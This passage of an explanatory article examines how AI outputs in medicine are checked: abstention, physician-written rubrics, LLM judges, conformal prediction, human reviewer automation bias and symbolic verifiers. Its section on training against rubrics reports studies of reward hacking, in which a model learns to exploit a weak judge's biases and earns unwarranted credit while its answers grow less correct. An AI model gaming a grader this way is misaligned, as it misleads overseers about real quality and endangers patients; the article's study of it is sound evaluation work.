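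Narrowing the system's scope can be sensible. The insurer could limit the system to requests that the documentary criteria settle, and the system would return "undecided" less often. But the insurer would still receive the hard requests, and the system's statistics would no longer include them. Jülich warns that a vendor can manipulate its abstention rate in this way and wants outside auditors to check the declared scope.

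### The cost of abstention

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests a month and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. Without automation, this takes about 1,670 hours, or the work of ten people. If the system escalated 28% of requests, as in Utah's pilot, 2,800 would remain, enough work for three people. If the checker passed only 15% of valid answers, as ARc did in its strictest setting, at least 8,500 would remain, and the clinic would still need nine people.

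The burden may also fall unevenly. A patient who has moved often, or whose doctor keeps paper records, is more likely to have gaps in their file and so to have to wait for a person. Jülich recommends tracking abstentions by group and guaranteeing a timely route to a human decision. Jülich also concedes that frustrated users may go back to a chatbot that always answers.

Large language models also present a technical obstacle, because the known methods for calculating a guaranteed range give ranges that are usually too wide to be conclusive. Jülich therefore allows statistical ranges as a practical substitute, but these give a weaker guarantee, as the section on conformal methods below explains.

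### Splitting a vague standard into small criteria

Doctors can list what a good answer to a particular patient's question should contain, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, uses such lists. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

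Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In two examples quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

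A total like this makes a poor admissibility condition. Suppose the good criteria for a question about warfarin add up to 30 points. An answer that meets all of them but also recommends the double dose scores 22 out of 30, or 73%, which would clear a pass mark of 70%. To use the rubric as an admissibility condition, a clinic would have to make some criteria absolute, so that an answer recommending the double dose fails regardless of its other points.

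Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it. An Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported its statements, so checking whether the sources supported them could not have replaced the rubrics.

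### How well the judges agree with doctors

Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other in a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians scored 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and met and unmet criteria count equally.

This is partly because physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders. The judgments cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

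Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians, such as unusual strictness, accounted for only 2.4%, and differences between criteria, such as bad wording, for 15.8%. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better information would therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation. Splitting a vague standard into criteria evidently leaves much of the vagueness in place.

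Overall agreement can also hide a judge's most important errors. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five models' judgments with those of physicians while building an app that answers midwives' questions in Zanzibar. The table covers the judgments on which the physicians agreed. The answer met the criterion in 85.2% of these, and the last column is calculated from that share.

| Judge | Met criteria that it passes | Unmet criteria that it passes | Share of its passes that are wrong |
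|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 14.8% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 55.4% | 9.1% |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 44.7% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 32.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.7% | 30.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 18.1% | 4.3% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement with physicians, 88.7%, but it passed more than half of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 made the fewest false passes, but it also rejected many criteria that the answers had met, which gave it the lowest overall agreement, 71.8%. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as a compromise.

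Other comparisons also find that the errors depend on the judge and the criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two cheaper alternatives to language models made about twice as many false passes as false rejections on HealthBench, while the errors of three language models were balanced or leaned towards false rejections. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and a jury of judges did little better. The paper recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that a judge from the same family as the system it grades may overlook the same mistakes.

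### Training against a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models, rewarding answers that the judge scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by exploiting the biases.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of each happens. They trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Before training, on 10.3% of all criteria, the judge gave credit that a majority of the stronger models rejected. During training, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly earned credits at first and 65% by the end.

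With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores, which the training didn't use, showed the same contrast. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In about a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In about another fifth, the answer only touched on the right topic. Breaking criteria into smaller pieces might prevent some of these errors.

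A better judge can't fix what the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, language-model evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those that judged the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. This is another case of a model gaming incomplete conditions, although doctors might have judged the answers differently.

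*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by leaving out criteria at random during training. It also checks whether the judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores fall, which is a sign that the model is probably exploiting the weaker judge. Constant generosity wouldn't explain the rise, because it would raise every score equally.

### Conformal prediction with 100 cases

Measured error rates describe a judge's past performance. Conformal methods use past cases to give a guarantee about the next one by letting the system return several possible answers.

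Suppose a hospital has a model that sorts patients into emergency, urgent and routine, and 100 past patients whose correct category it knows. For each of them, it calculates a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct category. A high score means the model did badly. To include the correct category at least 90% of the time, the hospital sets α = 0.1 and calculates

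k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91

where the brackets mean "round up". It sorts the 100 scores and takes the 91st smallest, q. For a new patient x, the system returns every category y whose score is no higher than q:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

If q is 0.85, the system keeps each category with a probability of at least 15%.

| Patient | Emergency | Urgent | Routine | Categories returned |
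|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 13% | 7% | Emergency |
| B | 45% | 35% | 20% | All three |

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 100, their score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 91 is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model returns more categories.

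The hospital could treat a single category as an answer and a longer list as "undecided". But the 90% applies to all patients together. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single category and the system misses the correct category for 100 of the 1,000. All 100 misses could be among the 600, which would make one in six of the single-category answers wrong.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of patient. An overall rate of 90% could mean 94% for nine-tenths of the patients and 54% for the remaining tenth, who might be children or people with a rare disease. The hospital can calibrate separately for children if it has enough past cases, but it cannot calibrate for one particular child because it has no sample of past cases of that child.

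The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of 100 past patients. With the hospital's actual set, the true rate will usually be between about 84% and 95%. And 100 cases are too few for some targets. For a 99.5% target, k would be 101, but the hospital has only 100 scores, so the system would have to return all three categories for every patient.

### Conformal methods for text

A model can write too many different discharge summaries for a program to score them all. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2024), Quach and colleagues instead have the model write drafts until a calibrated rule stops it. The rule is set so that, with a chosen probability, at least one of the drafts is acceptable.

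An "admission function" takes a case and a draft and returns 1 if the draft is acceptable and 0 if it is not, so it is an admissibility condition under another name. For chest X-rays, the researchers compared the findings in each draft with those in the radiologist's report. This comparison is possible only for past X-rays, because a new one has no report yet. The method therefore applies the success rate on past cases to new ones.

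A doctor who receives three drafts with a conformal guarantee knows that at least one is probably acceptable, but not which one. If the admission function ignores the size of a tumour, the guarantee does not cover it. Conformal methods can limit how often a system fails a standard, but someone still has to supply the standard. Jülich accepts conformal results as part of a certificate, but not as sufficient grounds for a categorical answer, because they describe a class of cases rather than the individual case.

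### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

All three methods send some cases to people, and many laws require a person to approve the result. Experiments have tested how often reviewers notice when the system is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

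In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested a common remedy for AI errors, which is to show clinicians the parts of an X-ray the model relied on. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. A normal AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but one with a built-in bias lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed what it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

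Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants. On a complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked alone. This is less direct evidence about human review, because the consultants used the AI to produce their own work instead of reviewing a finished recommendation.

The mammograms and written cases were tests, and doctors may be more careful or more rushed with real patients. Still, these results make it hard to assume that a reviewer removes most errors. Review can even add errors. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of them but spoil 38 of the 950 good ones, there are 58 bad decisions instead of 50.

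An institution can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. An institution could also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, although this would lose much of the time the system saves.

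### A proof for each output, or evidence about the system

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for a symbolic checker, one that applies explicit rules, when people can state the hard constraints, checking takes much less work than solving, and violations have serious consequences. In those cases, no output should reach the user without passing the checker.

The main example is Sudoku, where checking a solution takes less than a millionth of a second. One neural network, SATNet, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A conformal guarantee based on the first kind would not have applied to the second. The best purely neural system described still failed on about 10.5% of the harder puzzles. If a checker tests every answer and a conventional solver replaces the invalid ones, no invalid solution gets through.

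Kong and colleagues mainly argue that accuracy, like the error rate of the lender's refusals, is a property of a collection of outputs, while a certificate applies to a single output. They also reject language models as final judges because the models' rate of false passes is too high for the paper's 1% limit on violations. Ren's figures support this, since even GPT-5 was wrong in 4.3% of the cases it passed.

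Konrad and colleagues accept a wider range of evidence, including formal verification (proofs and type checks), empirical verification (clinical trials and field monitoring) and "social-normative" verification (appeals and institutional review). They require a system to have all six of their deployment properties, rather than a proof for each output. A very accurate system with no route of appeal fails, because strength in one property can't make up for the lack of another.

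A standard that includes monitoring is also demanding. In a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US, only 62 (9.0%) had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performs after release. Most of the others would presumably fail the monitoring requirement.

The two sides classify software tests differently. Kong and colleagues list programming among the fields where their approach works, with tests as the checker, and report that feedback from tests raised one model's success rate from 80% to 91%. Konrad and colleagues class tests as empirical evidence because they never cover every case. Konrad and colleagues' classification seems right, and even with feedback from tests, 9% of the programs were still wrong.

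Otherwise they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kong and colleagues limit their claim to constraints that people can specify. When only some constraints are known, they recommend checking those and estimating the rest. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding but has to predict toxicity. A clinic could likewise check the dose and the approved list on every renewal, and use trials and monitoring to estimate whether the drug still suits the patient. It has little reason to accept a 1% error rate on the dose when an exact check takes almost no effort, or to wait for a proof that the drug suits the patient when nobody knows how to write one.

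If a field has no verifier of any kind, Konrad and colleagues would not let a system make consequential decisions on its own. It could still support a named person who is accountable for the decision. That person would be in a similar position to the radiologists who were given wrong suggestions, so the institution would need to find out how often its reviewers catch mistakes.
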